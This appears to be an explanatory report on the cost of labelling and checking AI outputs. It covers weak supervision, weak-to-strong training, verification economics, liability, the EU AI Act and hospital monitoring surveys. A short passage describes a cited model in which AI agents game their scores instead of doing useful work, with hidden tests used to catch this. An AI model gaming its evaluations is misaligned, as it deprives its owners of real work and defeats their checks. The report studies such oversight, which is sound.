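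*Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning* (Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known medical example. Rules that detect bleeding are very hard to write for brain scans but much easier to write for radiologists' reports, so clinicians wrote rules for the reports. The researchers then used the resulting labels to train a model that takes only the scan as input. One rule marked a chest X-ray as abnormal if its report had a word beginning with "pneumo". Others used the length of the report, because short reports tend to describe normal cases.

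They did this for chest X-rays, knee X-rays, head scans and recordings of brain activity. Each task took an average of 14 rules, about six lines of code each, and less than eight hours of clinicians' time. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of model on large hand-labelled sets, such as 50,000 chest X-rays, and on a tenth of each set. They scored the models by how often they ranked a randomly chosen abnormal case above a randomly chosen normal one. On average, the models trained with rules scored 8.5 points higher than those trained on the smaller sets and 3.75 points lower than those trained on the full ones. For chest X-rays and head scans, the difference from the full set was not statistically significant. For knee X-rays and brain recordings, the models trained with rules did only about as well as those trained on the smaller set.

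A radiologist typically takes 98 seconds to read a chest X-ray, so labelling 50,000 would take about 1,360 hours. At $180 an hour, that would cost $245,000, compared with $1,440 for eight hours of rule-writing. The real saving is smaller, because the clinicians also labelled about 200 cases per task to check their rules, which took about as long as writing them. The 50,000 X-rays also didn't have to be labelled for the study, because radiologists had already recorded their verdicts during routine work.

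The method depends on expert judgement that somebody has already paid for. A radiologist had read every scan and written down the findings, and the rules only extracted them. The hospital has a similar record in the edits that doctors make before they sign a draft. If a doctor added the name of a medicine, a rule could label it as an omission from the draft. A model trained on thousands of these edits could flag similar omissions in new drafts. It would also learn to miss the errors that doctors miss, such as wrongly expanded abbreviations, which doctors mostly missed in the paediatric emergency trial.

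Adding old, unlabelled records improves the method without taking more of clinicians' time. According to the theory that Dunnmon and colleagues rely on, if the rules are independent enough, the error from imperfect training shrinks with the square root of the number of unlabelled cases, so four times as many reports would halve it. Hand-labelled cases reduce the error at the same rate. In the experiments, performance kept rising as the researchers added reports.

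### Language models as rule writers

Language models can now write many of the rules, though early attempts were poor. *AutoWS-Bench-101* (Roberts, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested automatic rule-writing methods with 100 labels per task. In many settings, the methods beat a simple classifier trained on the same labels only if they also used a large pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write rules for their legal task. Only 15% of the labels from GPT-4o's rules were correct, compared with 91% from the law student's rules.

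Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, got much better results with Claude Opus 5.5 on a different kind of task. They used collections in which trained assessors had graded each document's relevance to a search query. For each query, Opus wrote three short programs that grade documents by looking for words, dates and phrases, and the researchers averaged the three grades. Writing the programs cost 17 to 49 cents per query and running them cost nothing, so they were cheaper than having Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade the documents when a query had more than about 200 to 350 documents.

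On three collections of web passages, the programs agreed with the assessors about as well as Sonnet did. On TREC-COVID, a collection of medical papers, they agreed less well than Sonnet, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51 compared with 0.68. Showing Claude 16 human labels per query raised the programs' alpha to 0.63. But the researchers picked those 16 from every grade, which an organisation can't do before it knows the grades. An open-weight model wrote significantly worse programs than Claude.

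The programs failed as rules usually do, by missing text that used different wording. For the query "what is cold bridging", all three looked for phrases such as "thermal bridge" and gave the lowest grade to a passage that explained the idea without them. A rule that searches contracts for "at our sole discretion" would likewise miss "as we see fit".

Other tools try to make rules easier to write or more varied. *DALL* (2026) lets experts describe a rule in a structured form, without code. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) combines rules about wording, written by a language model, with rules based on meaning or on statistical patterns in the dataset.

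An organisation can also have a model grader label the training cases directly instead of writing rules. The hospital's grader could label 50,000 old drafts at 12 cents each for $6,000, the price of 100 expert labels. Unlike a keyword rule, the grader would detect an omission however the draft was worded. But the hospital couldn't easily see why the grader had given a draft a particular label, or correct the grader by changing one line.

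### When the law or a guideline changes

Dunnmon and colleagues note that when the categories change, a clinician can edit a rule and run it again, whereas a hand-labelled training set generally needs relabelling from scratch. If a new law made it unfair to raise prices with less than 30 days' notice, a lawyer would change Rule C so that "we will notify you" counts as fair only if the sentence specifies at least 30 days. The developer would then rerun the rules on every contract and retrain the model, without the lawyer having to reread any training sentences. Being able to edit rules is especially useful after a court decision like *Loper Bright*, which affects many labels at once.

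A lawyer still has to relabel the test sentences that the change affects, because outdated labels would count some of the updated model's correct answers as errors. Editing also works better in response to a new rule than in response to a handful of mistakes. Agichtein and colleagues tried four ways of correcting their programs from labelled errors, and none improved agreement on new passages.

Rules can sometimes be reused on new material. Zhang and colleagues translated Chinese and Japanese requests to a voice assistant into English and applied rules written for English. Matching the result took more than 1,000 clean labels in each language. A law firm could do the same with contracts in another language, but contracts under a different legal system would need different rules.

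### A few good labels or many poor ones

Weak labels can also come from people or models with less expertise than an expert labeler. If a medical student would label a draft for $6, the hospital could buy 1,000 student labels for the price of 100 from its doctors. Whether the student labels or the doctors' labels produce a better model depends on the budget and on how much relevant knowledge the model already has.

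A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can give more accurate answers than those labels, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation. Burns and colleagues showed this in 2023 with pretrained models and labels that were often less than 90% accurate. The usual explanation is that the strong model already learned what it needs during pretraining, and the labels mainly specify which question to answer.

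Zhu and colleagues found some support for this in smaller models. They trained language models on weak labels and compared the models' answers with both the weak labels and the correct ones. Early in training, a model pretrained on a large body of text matched the correct labels better than the weak ones. Models pretrained on far less text learned the mistakes in the weak labels sooner. Even the model with more pretraining reproduced more of the mistakes if training went on too long, so the developer has to stop in time and needs correct labels to know when.

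Mallen and Belrose asked how to divide a fixed budget between good and weak labels. They used yes-or-no language tasks, including science questions and questions about social situations. They assumed that a good label costs $1 and a weak one $0.10. A very small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, supplied the weak labels. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, on weak labels first and then on good ones, and looked for the best mix at each budget. The table gives averages over three tasks. In the version with a prompt, each case came with two solved examples.

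| Budget | Best accuracy | Best accuracy with a prompt | Weak share of labels | Weak share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% | about 47% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% | about 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% | 0% |

Mallen and Belrose describe three regimes. With a budget of $64 or less, the buyer can't afford enough good labels to teach the model much and should buy only weak ones ("quantity-dominant"). From $256 to just under $1,024, the buyer should get both kinds ("mixed"), because weak labels soon stop helping and a smaller number of good ones can correct what the model has learned. From about $1,024, the buyer should get only good labels ("quality-dominant").

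At $60 for a good label and $6 for a weak one, these boundaries would be about $3,800, $15,000 and $61,000. The hospital shouldn't rely on those figures, because the tasks had roughly equal numbers of yes and no answers, whereas only 5% of the hospital's drafts are wrong. Larger models also need fewer labels. When Mallen and Belrose trained GPT-4o-mini on a version of the exam MMLU, ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's service accepted, were enough for 92% accuracy, so weak labels were unnecessary. With current models, good labels are probably the better choice at much smaller budgets, at least for tasks the model is already capable of doing.

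The two solved examples in the prompt raised accuracy by up to five points for almost no money. Weak labels worked about as well as good ones in these examples, but label quality mattered a lot in training.

Weak labels are most dangerous where the labeller is consistently wrong. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines cases where a strong model becomes confidently wrong in its weak teacher's blind spots. If students never noticed when a draft left out a medicine that had been stopped, 10,000 of their labels would teach the model that such drafts are fine. The paper suggests that wide variation in the strong model's confidence may be an early warning of this problem.

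Later work has improved weak-to-strong training, though only in small experiments so far. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered. For example, say the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 90% with correct labels. If the strong model reaches 67% with the teacher's labels, it has recovered 7 of the 30 points, or 0.23. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning known methods on a test of predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, and their best score was also 0.23. Nine Claude agents then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

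The best method also worked on maths and coding tasks, but another that had done well on chat failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with their production systems, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance. The agents also had help that a hospital would lack. Their methods used weak labels for training, but while developing them the agents could submit answers as often as they liked to a program that scored them against a large set of correct labels.

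### Choosing the case and the expert

Active learning uses the model's current state to choose which cases an expert labels next. In its simplest form, the expert gets the cases the model is least sure about. Mallen and Belrose tried this after the first round of training on weak labels. With a budget of $257, it raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, but at most other budgets it made no difference. It also slows the project, because the experts have to wait for the first round to finish.

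*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025) describes results from Google that look much stronger. Google replaced about 100,000 labels from crowd workers with 250 to 450 expert labels on cases near the model's decision boundary, chosen over five or six rounds. The model's agreement with experts rose by 55% to 65%. Google changed both who did the labelling and which cases they labelled, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the cases.

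Choosing which cases to label is especially useful when one class is rare. The hospital's doctors would have to label about 1,000 randomly chosen drafts, at a cost of $60,000, to find 50 wrong ones. If 70% of the drafts that a model grader flags are wrong, the doctors would have to label only about 72 flagged drafts, for $4,300. All 50 would be errors that the grader can already catch, so the doctors should also read some drafts on which the rules disagree or the model is unsure.

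Experts also differ in price and knowledge. *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* (Wu, Moraffah and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses the question and the expert together. It uses each expert's publications to estimate which questions they can answer. An expert who wrote the paper behind a question can presumably answer it, but the system doesn't assume that other experts can't. It then learns to choose the question-expert pairs that improve the model most per dollar and to avoid overlapping questions.

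The researchers tested the method with a medical doctor and four doctoral students, on questions about sepsis and cancer that an older model, Llama 2 7B, couldn't answer. After training on $100 worth of answers, the model got 15.2% of test questions right, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The next best method reached 12.5%, and choosing both questions and experts at random reached 7.5%. Always asking the cheapest expert reached 11.4%, so some of the gain came from choosing which expert to ask.

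The $100 budget is hypothetical, because the experts answered during normal working hours and the researchers assigned prices of 50 cents per answer for the doctor and 10 or 20 cents for the students. If the doctor's answers cost $30 each and the ratios stayed the same, the budget would be $6,000. The gap between the best two methods is fairly small, and all the scores are low. The study supports sending cardiac cases to cardiologists, which a hospital would probably do anyway, but it gives little idea of how much money that would save.

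### Specialists who can only rule an answer out

Some cases need more knowledge than any one expert has. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness isn't a heart problem without knowing what it is. In *Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to use such partial answers, which they call complementary labels. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*.

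Suppose an AI system chooses among K possible diagnoses, and for each case a specialist rules out one wrong diagnosis. It is tempting to count how often the system avoids the excluded answer and call that its accuracy. This gives too high a figure, because a wrong system will usually avoid it by luck. If each of the K − 1 wrong answers is equally likely to be the excluded one, a system that is wrong will pick it with probability 1/(K − 1). With A as the true accuracy and q as the share of cases in which the system avoids the excluded answer,

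1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1)

and therefore

A = 1 − (K − 1)(1 − q)

With five possible diagnoses, a system that avoids the excluded one 95% of the time is right in only 80% of cases.

Each partial answer carries less information than a full diagnosis, so the hospital needs more of them. For the same precision, it needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many, where K is the number of possible diagnoses and A is the accuracy. With five diagnoses, that is 4.75 times as many at 80% accuracy and about 4.2 times as many at 95%. Ruling out a diagnosis therefore saves money only if it costs less than about a fifth of the price of a full diagnosis at 80% accuracy, or about a quarter at 95%. It may still be worth doing when nobody can give the full diagnosis.

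Yin and colleagues evaluated language models using complementary labels and no answer key. They also used the labels to design an AI agent automatically, and the agent performed better as a result. When a few full labels are available, two further formulas combine them with the partial ones.

The assumption about which answer gets excluded is easy to violate. If cardiologists see every patient with chest pain and always rule out the same heart condition, some wrong answers will be excluded far more often than others. The hospital could instead pick one of the five diagnoses at random for each case and ask the relevant specialist whether it is correct. A "no" is then a valid complementary label, and a "yes" is a full label. The method has no advantage for discharge summaries, which either pass or fail, because ruling out one answer identifies the other.

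### Matching the method to the budget

The number of good labels an organisation can afford per class is a better guide than the total. The thresholds below come mostly from older, smaller models, so they are probably too high for current ones.

| Good labels available for training | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 10 per class | Rules or a model grader's labels, then further training on the good labels |
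| About 10 to 50 per class | Good labels on uncertain or disputed cases, with weak labels if they are cheap to produce |
| More than about 50 per class | Good labels alone, unless the rules already exist |
| None, because no expert can judge the whole case | Complementary labels from several specialists |

Rules deserve more weight than they have in the table if the law or guideline changes often, or if each case already comes with a useful text, such as a radiology report.

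In every row, the organisation also needs a separate expert-labelled test set. The hospital's may cost more than the training. To estimate the share of wrong drafts its new model catches, to within about ten percentage points, the hospital again needs roughly 60 wrong drafts, including ones that the grader misses. If 5% of drafts are wrong, doctors would have to read about 1,200 randomly chosen drafts to find that many, at a cost of $72,000. Sampling flagged and unflagged drafts separately would reduce that somewhat, but doctors would still have to read many drafts that look fine.

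The hospital can avoid most of this cost if it has already paid for a full round of 1,825 labels to measure the assistant's error rate. The labeled drafts contain about 91 errors, enough to estimate the share of errors the model catches to within about eight percentage points. They can serve as the test set as long as nobody uses them to write rules, choose settings or train the model.

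## When checking is worth its price

Graders, sampling and cheap labels make checking cheaper, but an organisation can still decide not to pay for it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) modelled that decision in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that as AI makes work very cheap to produce, people's capacity to check it will limit how much of it is useful.

### The cost to verify

The cost to verify is what it costs a person to establish whether an AI output is right. In the model,

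cost to verify = expert's wage × delay / expert's experience

The delay before events show whether an output was right ranges from milliseconds for code that fails to compile to years for an investment in a new company. Experience makes checking easier because a practised expert can often judge an output without waiting for the result.

Each deployer also has a budget, the most it will pay to check a given task. Deployment is safe only if AI does the task for less than a person's wage and checking it costs no more than that budget. These two conditions produce four zones, shown here with one example task from each profession.

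| Zone | AI cheaper than a person? | Checking within budget? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Finance: spotting payments with stolen cards, which cardholders soon dispute |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Law: drafting a contract whose flaws appear only in a dispute years later |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Security: testing whether an intruder can walk into a server room |
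| Pure tacit | No | No | Medicine: helping a family decide whether to stop treatment |

A task can change zones even if the AI stays the same. For example, the discharge assistant is in the safe zone if the hospital will pay $60 to have each draft checked, and in the runaway risk zone if it won't.

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to deploy AI in the runaway risk zone anyway, because the firm keeps the savings while other people bear much of the harm. In the model, a firm chooses its checking budget to minimise

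spending on checks + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

L is the amount of work the AI does, s is the share of it that people can check, τ measures how closely the AI follows its users' intentions, and ℓ is what unchecked failures cost the firm. The best budget for checking rises with ℓ and L and falls as τ rises. If ℓ is close to zero, the firm checks as little as it can.

The paper doesn't estimate any of these quantities for a real profession, and it only sketches the extensions on liability and markets. It is more useful for identifying what affects the decision than for predicting how much checking firms will do.

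### Whether delay makes checking expensive

Delay is the most doubtful part of the formula. Suppose a lawyer needs an hour to check a contract. By the formula, the check costs 260 times as much if flaws take five years to appear rather than a week, although the lawyer does the same work. Catalini and colleagues explain that the price covers more than reading time, since whoever approves the contract is responsible for it until it is known whether the contract is flawed.

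But errors create that responsibility whether or not anyone checks. If an update makes the hospital's assistant leave out stopped medicines in 1% of drafts, it produces 46 faulty drafts a month, and 276 in six months if nobody notices. A longer delay makes an early check more valuable, but in the formula it only makes the check less affordable.

Delay raises the price of checking when free labels would arrive too late to be useful. A bank gets some fraud labels free when customers dispute charges, but a law firm that can't wait five years for a dispute has to buy a lawyer's opinion. Delay can also shrink the budget for checking, because a loss ten years away has a present value of 61% of its amount at 5% interest, and the manager who approved the system may have left by then.

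*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) treats the effort of checking more naturally, as something that rises with the depth of the check. A shallow check catches obvious errors, while a deeper one means recalculating the answer, comparing outside sources or consulting an expert. This fits the wide range of published reading times, from under three minutes to over 45. The model also predicts abrupt changes in behaviour, so a small rise in the effort required could lead a ward to stop checking altogether.

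Experience doesn't always lower the cost of checking either. Catalini and colleagues point out that experts' pay may rise faster than their efficiency. If a more experienced expert works twice as fast but earns three times as much per hour, each check costs 50% more. In the survey of people who score software flaws, those with more years of practice were no more accurate.

### What AI help does to the price

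In the model, a firm can also replace the expert with an AI checker, which gets cheaper as computing power grows. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, because a checker that resembles the system tends to miss the same errors. They assume this effect is large but don't measure it. Kohli found that the votes of nine graders were worth about as much as two independent votes, which supports the warning. But a hospital can use doctors' labels to correct for its grader's mistakes, and in the earlier example, using a grader with this correction still cut the price of a round to about $74,000.

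AI can also help the doctor check by linking each statement to the patient's record. If these links cut the reading time from ten minutes to four, the cost of a check would fall from $60 to $24. But doctors might then read only the linked passages and miss more omissions.

### A rival view of the market

Early reactions to the paper contained little criticism of its economics. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, called it fun, and Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives* praised its clarity but noted that it isn't simple. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents a stronger challenge. It models firms whose AI agents divert effort from useful work to scoring well. The owners can pay for checks that make this harder, such as hidden tests of the agent's code.

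In this model, owners lose useful work when an agent games its score, so they have their own reason to prevent it and don't necessarily buy too little checking. If one firm's failures don't add to a risk that all firms share, society would gain from a small coordinated cut in checking. Where firms do share such a risk, checking has an added benefit because it makes losses less likely for everyone. In both cases, moving some money from extra AI capacity to checking would help.

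The two models differ mainly in who suffers from an error. A software firm that ships broken code loses customers, so it has good reason to test. When a discharge summary omits a medicine, the patient and the family doctor bear the harm, and the hospital may never hear about it. Catalini and colleagues' prediction is therefore more plausible for the hospital than for the software firm.

### When to check every output

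The hospital can calculate whether it should check every draft. Doing so pays if

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > price of a check

If a check costs $60, 5% of drafts contain an error, and checkers catch 80% of errors, checking is worth its price only if the loss per error exceeds $1,500, or 60/(0.05 × 0.8). Checking all 55,200 drafts in a year would cost $3.3 million and catch about 2,200 errors.

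The $1,500 is an average over all errors, most of which do little harm. Suppose one error in 100 causes $200,000 in harm and the rest cost nothing. The average loss is then $2,000, and checking pays. If only one error in 1,000 does such harm, the average is $200, and checking doesn't pay. So the hospital needs to know how often errors hurt patients as well as how often they occur.

Stakes also differ between users of the same system. In a numerical example in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025), a low-stakes user gains 1 from a correct answer and loses 1.5 from an invented one, while a high-stakes user gains 3 or loses 10. Replacing an invented answer with a correct one is therefore worth 2.5 to the low-stakes user and 13 to the high-stakes user, so the high-stakes user should be willing to pay about five times as much for the same check.

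As AI makes fewer errors, each error has to cost more before checking is worthwhile. At an error rate of 1%, a $60 check pays for itself only if an error costs at least $7,500, and at 0.1% only if it costs at least $75,000. An organisation can't safely stop checking on these grounds unless it has measured the error rate.

Screening drafts with a cheap grader is worthwhile unless errors cost very little, but it weakens the case for having doctors read the rest. The grader that catches 70% of errors and flags 1.6% of good drafts costs 12 cents a draft. If one doctor reads each flagged draft for $30, the total is about $1.63 for every draft the assistant writes. Assuming the doctor confirms all the real errors, this is worthwhile once an error costs more than $46. Only 1.6% of the unflagged drafts are wrong, so paying $60 to have each of those read makes sense only if an error costs more than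 about $4,700.

### Why monitoring favours large deployers

Monitoring an AI by sampling its outputs costs nearly the same however much the AI is used, because the required sample size depends on the error rate and the margin of error but not on the number of outputs. A round of 1,825 labels costs a small clinic and a national chain the same $109,500.

The round pays for itself only if it leads someone to fix a problem. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the error rate has doubled from 5% to 10%, and the round reveals this three months before anyone would otherwise have noticed. At the hospital, that prevents 69 errors on average, so the round pays for itself if each error costs more than about $1,590. The table repeats the calculation for a larger and a smaller deployer.

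| Outputs a year | Cost of one round per output | Loss per error at which the round pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | $0.11 | $88 |
| 55,200 (the hospital) | $1.98 | $1,590 |
| 10,000 | $10.95 | $8,760 |

If the small deployer only wants the error rate for last year's 10,000 outputs, the finite population correction lowers the cost slightly, to $92,600 for about 1,540 labels. The deployer saves far more by accepting a much less precise result. A margin of 2.5 points requires 292 labels, which cost $17,520 a round, or $1.75 an output.

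Checking an individual output costs $60 at any scale, so a small deployer with serious stakes may do better to check every output than to run a monitoring programme. At 1,000 outputs a year, checking them all costs $60,000, which is less than a full round of monitoring.

### Pooling labels

Ten hospitals with 10,000 drafts each could share one round. Each would pay $10,950, or about $1.10 a draft, and together they would know their average error rate to within one percentage point.

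The average may not describe any one hospital. Each hospital contributes only about 183 labels, which on their own give a margin of error of 3.2 points. A hospital can narrow this margin by combining its own result with the group's, giving the group more weight if the hospitals are similar. The margin for each hospital falls to about 1.3 points if the hospitals' true rates typically differ from the average by half a point, but only to about 2.5 if they differ by two points.

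Pooling is more useful for rare errors. Showing that life-threatening errors occur in fewer than one draft in 10,000 takes 30,000 labels, but each of the ten hospitals would need to supply only 3,000. The limit would still apply only to the group's average error rate.

Confidentiality is the most obvious obstacle, since a doctor at one hospital usually can't open another hospital's records. The hospitals would have to agree on what counts as an error, but their own doctors disagree about what a family doctor needs to know. A shared error rate could also become evidence in a lawsuit.

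Deployers also have an incentive to let others pay for checking. Catalini and colleagues describe checking as a public good, because each deployer pays the full price of its own checks while the resulting tools and knowledge help everyone. Labels are also valuable property because they can train AI. Catalini and colleagues give conflicting advice here, encouraging companies to treat data for checking AI as a competitive advantage and governments to treat it as a public good.

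A vendor that serves 100 such hospitals could monitor their combined million outputs a year for 11 cents each, if the hospitals gave its reviewers access to the records. But the vendor has an incentive to report a low error rate, so someone independent should draw the sample and choose the reviewers.

### Liability and insurance

A hospital that bears only part of the loss from its errors will check too little. If it pays a quarter of the loss and patients bear the rest, a $60 check is worth it to the hospital only if an error would cost at least $6,000 in total. Full liability would lower that threshold to $1,500. Liability has less effect when nobody can trace the harm to the draft, which is common when the harm appears months later.

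Insurance replaces an uncertain future loss with a yearly premium, and the insurer has to know the error rate to set it. Suppose one error in 1,000 leads to a $200,000 claim. At a 5% error rate, the expected claims are $10 a draft. With 100 labels, the insurer could estimate them only to within a range of about $1.50 to $18.50, while 1,825 labels would narrow the range to $8 to $12. A cautious insurer would charge for that uncertainty, so better monitoring could lower the premium. But if the premium didn't depend on monitoring, insurance would weaken the hospital's reason to check.

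Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to start selling insured results instead of software. That would favour companies with enough capital to pay claims and enough expert-labelled data to price them, so a few large firms might end up doing most of the checking. Reputation can also encourage checking. In *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, sellers who value future business more put more effort into it.

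### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires both providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to monitor them. Providers develop the systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers use them. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires providers to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers to provide competent human oversight, monitor the system's operation, keep logs for at least six months and report risks and incidents.

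Neither article sets a sample size, a margin of error or a maximum error rate. A provider that only waited for complaints would struggle to call its monitoring active and systematic, but it is unclear whether the provider would have to buy expert labels. European Commission guidance, due by 2 September 2027, will include a template for monitoring plans and may settle this. Makers of medical devices and some financial institutions can add the monitoring to systems they already run under other EU laws.

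In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the rules for high-risk AI systems. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas and from 2 August 2028 to those in products covered by safety law. National Law Review's examples are credit assessment for the listed areas and medical devices for the products. According to the regulation, the rules were postponed because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which made compliance harder than expected.

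The postponement covers deployers' duties, but providers' position is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists 2 August 2026 as the start of providers' monitoring duty, and the EU didn't postpone the chapter that contains this duty. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed chapter, so the duty probably has little practical effect yet.

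Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Vendors therefore have a reason to release products before the rules apply and avoid major redesigns afterwards.

The hospital's assistant may never be subject to these duties. A medical AI system generally counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment. Under the 2026 regulation, a tool meant only to assist users or save time isn't a safety component. A program that only drafts letters could well not count as high-risk, even though one wrong letter in 20 could change a patient's care.

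### Who will do the checking later

Junior doctors often write discharge summaries, and doing so teaches them what a summary can leave out. If the assistant writes them all, the hospital may have fewer doctors in ten years who can spot an omission. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. In a simple version of their model, the stock of experience settles at

experience = (routine work + deliberate practice) / rate at which skills fade

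Suppose trainees spend 40% of their time on routine work and 5% on deliberate practice, and AI halves the routine work. Their experience falls by 44%, and by the paper's formula the cost to verify rises by 80% if wages stay the same. Trainees could make up for the lost experience with more simulated cases, but someone would have to pay for time that produces no useful work.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) explains why employers might let this happen. Novices work in exchange for learning things from experts that nobody has written down. If AI lets experts do the work alone, they have less reason to take on a novice. This saves the employer money now, but the profession eventually loses the skill that novices would have learned.

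Employment figures partly support the argument. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of that age group in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. The 2025 study found declines mainly where AI replaced people's work, and stable or growing employment where it assisted them. If that pattern holds, a hospital that has juniors draft with the assistant's help would lose less expertise than one that excludes them from drafting.

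These figures measure jobs rather than skill, and a fall in junior hiring would take years to reduce the number of senior reviewers. Medicine also has some protection, because doctors need supervised training to qualify, however much a hospital would save by automating their work. Law firms and banks are freer to cut junior posts.

Robotic surgery provides more direct evidence on skills. Beane (2019), whom Catalini and colleagues also cite, found that the robots left trainee surgeons with too little practice through the approved route. This supports the worry about lost practice, although some trainees learned by unofficial means instead.

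AI may also help people learn. Catalini and colleagues cite experiments in which it helped less-skilled workers the most. But a novice who produces better work with AI hasn't necessarily learned to judge that work, so the two abilities need separate tests. Catalini and colleagues also expect AI to generate realistic practice cases, but doubt that these could take experts beyond what the AI can already do. Fewer reviewers may also be needed if graders keep improving and experts only have to settle disputes.

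The hospital can train new reviewers on its 1,825 labelled drafts. A junior doctor could read 50 of the wrong drafts and 50 good ones without seeing the verdicts, then compare notes with a senior colleague. At ten minutes a draft, the reading would take about 17 hours. It would also show what share of errors the doctor catches, to within about 11 percentage points.

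## Monitoring in medicine and law, where most labels must be bought

An organisation monitors an AI system adequately if it has a current error rate, measured on its own cases against a valid reference standard, and if someone has a duty to act on the result. A rate measured before the vendor last changed the model isn't current, and a rate from another hospital may not hold for the organisation's own patients. The duty is necessary because measuring the rate protects people only if someone acts when it rises.

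A hospital that buys 1,825 adjudicated labels every quarter meets most of this test for its discharge assistant. To meet all of it, the hospital also needs, for example, its medical director to have agreed in advance to suspend the assistant when the error rate passes 8%. Few uses of AI in medicine or law come this close to meeting the test. The closest is the narrow legal task of sorting documents for a lawsuit, where lawyers have spent more than a decade measuring what their software misses.

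### What US hospitals report

The best figures for medicine come from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, meaning models that sort patients or give them a risk score, such as the chance of returning to hospital within a month. The table shows how many hospitals with these models had evaluated them on local data.

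| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | Evaluation or monitoring after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated at least a few models | 82% | 74% | 79% |
| Evaluated all or most models | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Independent hospitals | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Members of multi-hospital systems | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access hospitals (small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Government-owned hospitals | 53% | 43% | 48% |
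| For-profit hospitals | 83% | 83% | 81% |

The rows for hospital types appear to use the stricter count (all or most models), because their average matches the second row rather than the first.

A study by Paige Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs* gives lower figures. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where Nong works, 61% of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Chang and colleagues found that in 2023, 63% of hospitals had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. The two studies therefore probably agree, and the difference from 82% is mostly due to definitions.

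Both studies found that richer and better-connected hospitals check their AI models more. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local evaluation was more common in hospitals with higher margins and in those that belonged to a system. The gap between system members and independent hospitals also grew between 2023 and 2024, as the share that evaluated all or most models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among system members and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals.

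The wording of the question may explain some of that gap. Hospitals could count any evaluation that used data from "your hospital or health system", so one study at a system's largest hospital might count for all its members. Sharing a study saves money by spreading a fixed cost over many sites, but it doesn't give each site a local error rate.

The survey also doesn't show whether the evaluations were adequate. Hospitals didn't have to report when they had evaluated a model, on how many cases, against what standard or with what result, so a single test at installation counts towards the accuracy figures. Between 15% and 21% answered "don't know", even though the questionnaire goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's IT. Only about 3% to 5% said they had evaluated none of their models. By contrast, *From Algorithm to Bedside*, an August 2026 article for clinicians, states that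 most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. The survey results and this claim could both be true, because a hospital can honestly report "post-implementation evaluation" after a single check.

In the survey, 74% of hospitals said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating models, and only 3% named nobody. Accountability for evaluation is weaker than authority to switch a model off. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient-safety organisation ECRI, urges hospitals to settle who has that authority before they introduce a tool. Someone has to be able to override it, suspend it across a unit and decide when it is safe to restart.

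### Risk scores, where the labels are free

Most of these models predict events that the hospital will record anyway. MedTech Dive reports that 92% of hospitals used them to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness. An analyst can check a readmission score by counting the patients who came back, so the hospital doesn't have to pay a doctor for labels. Yet only 58% of hospitals monitored all or most of their models after introducing them, and the price of expert labels can't be the main reason the others monitored fewer.

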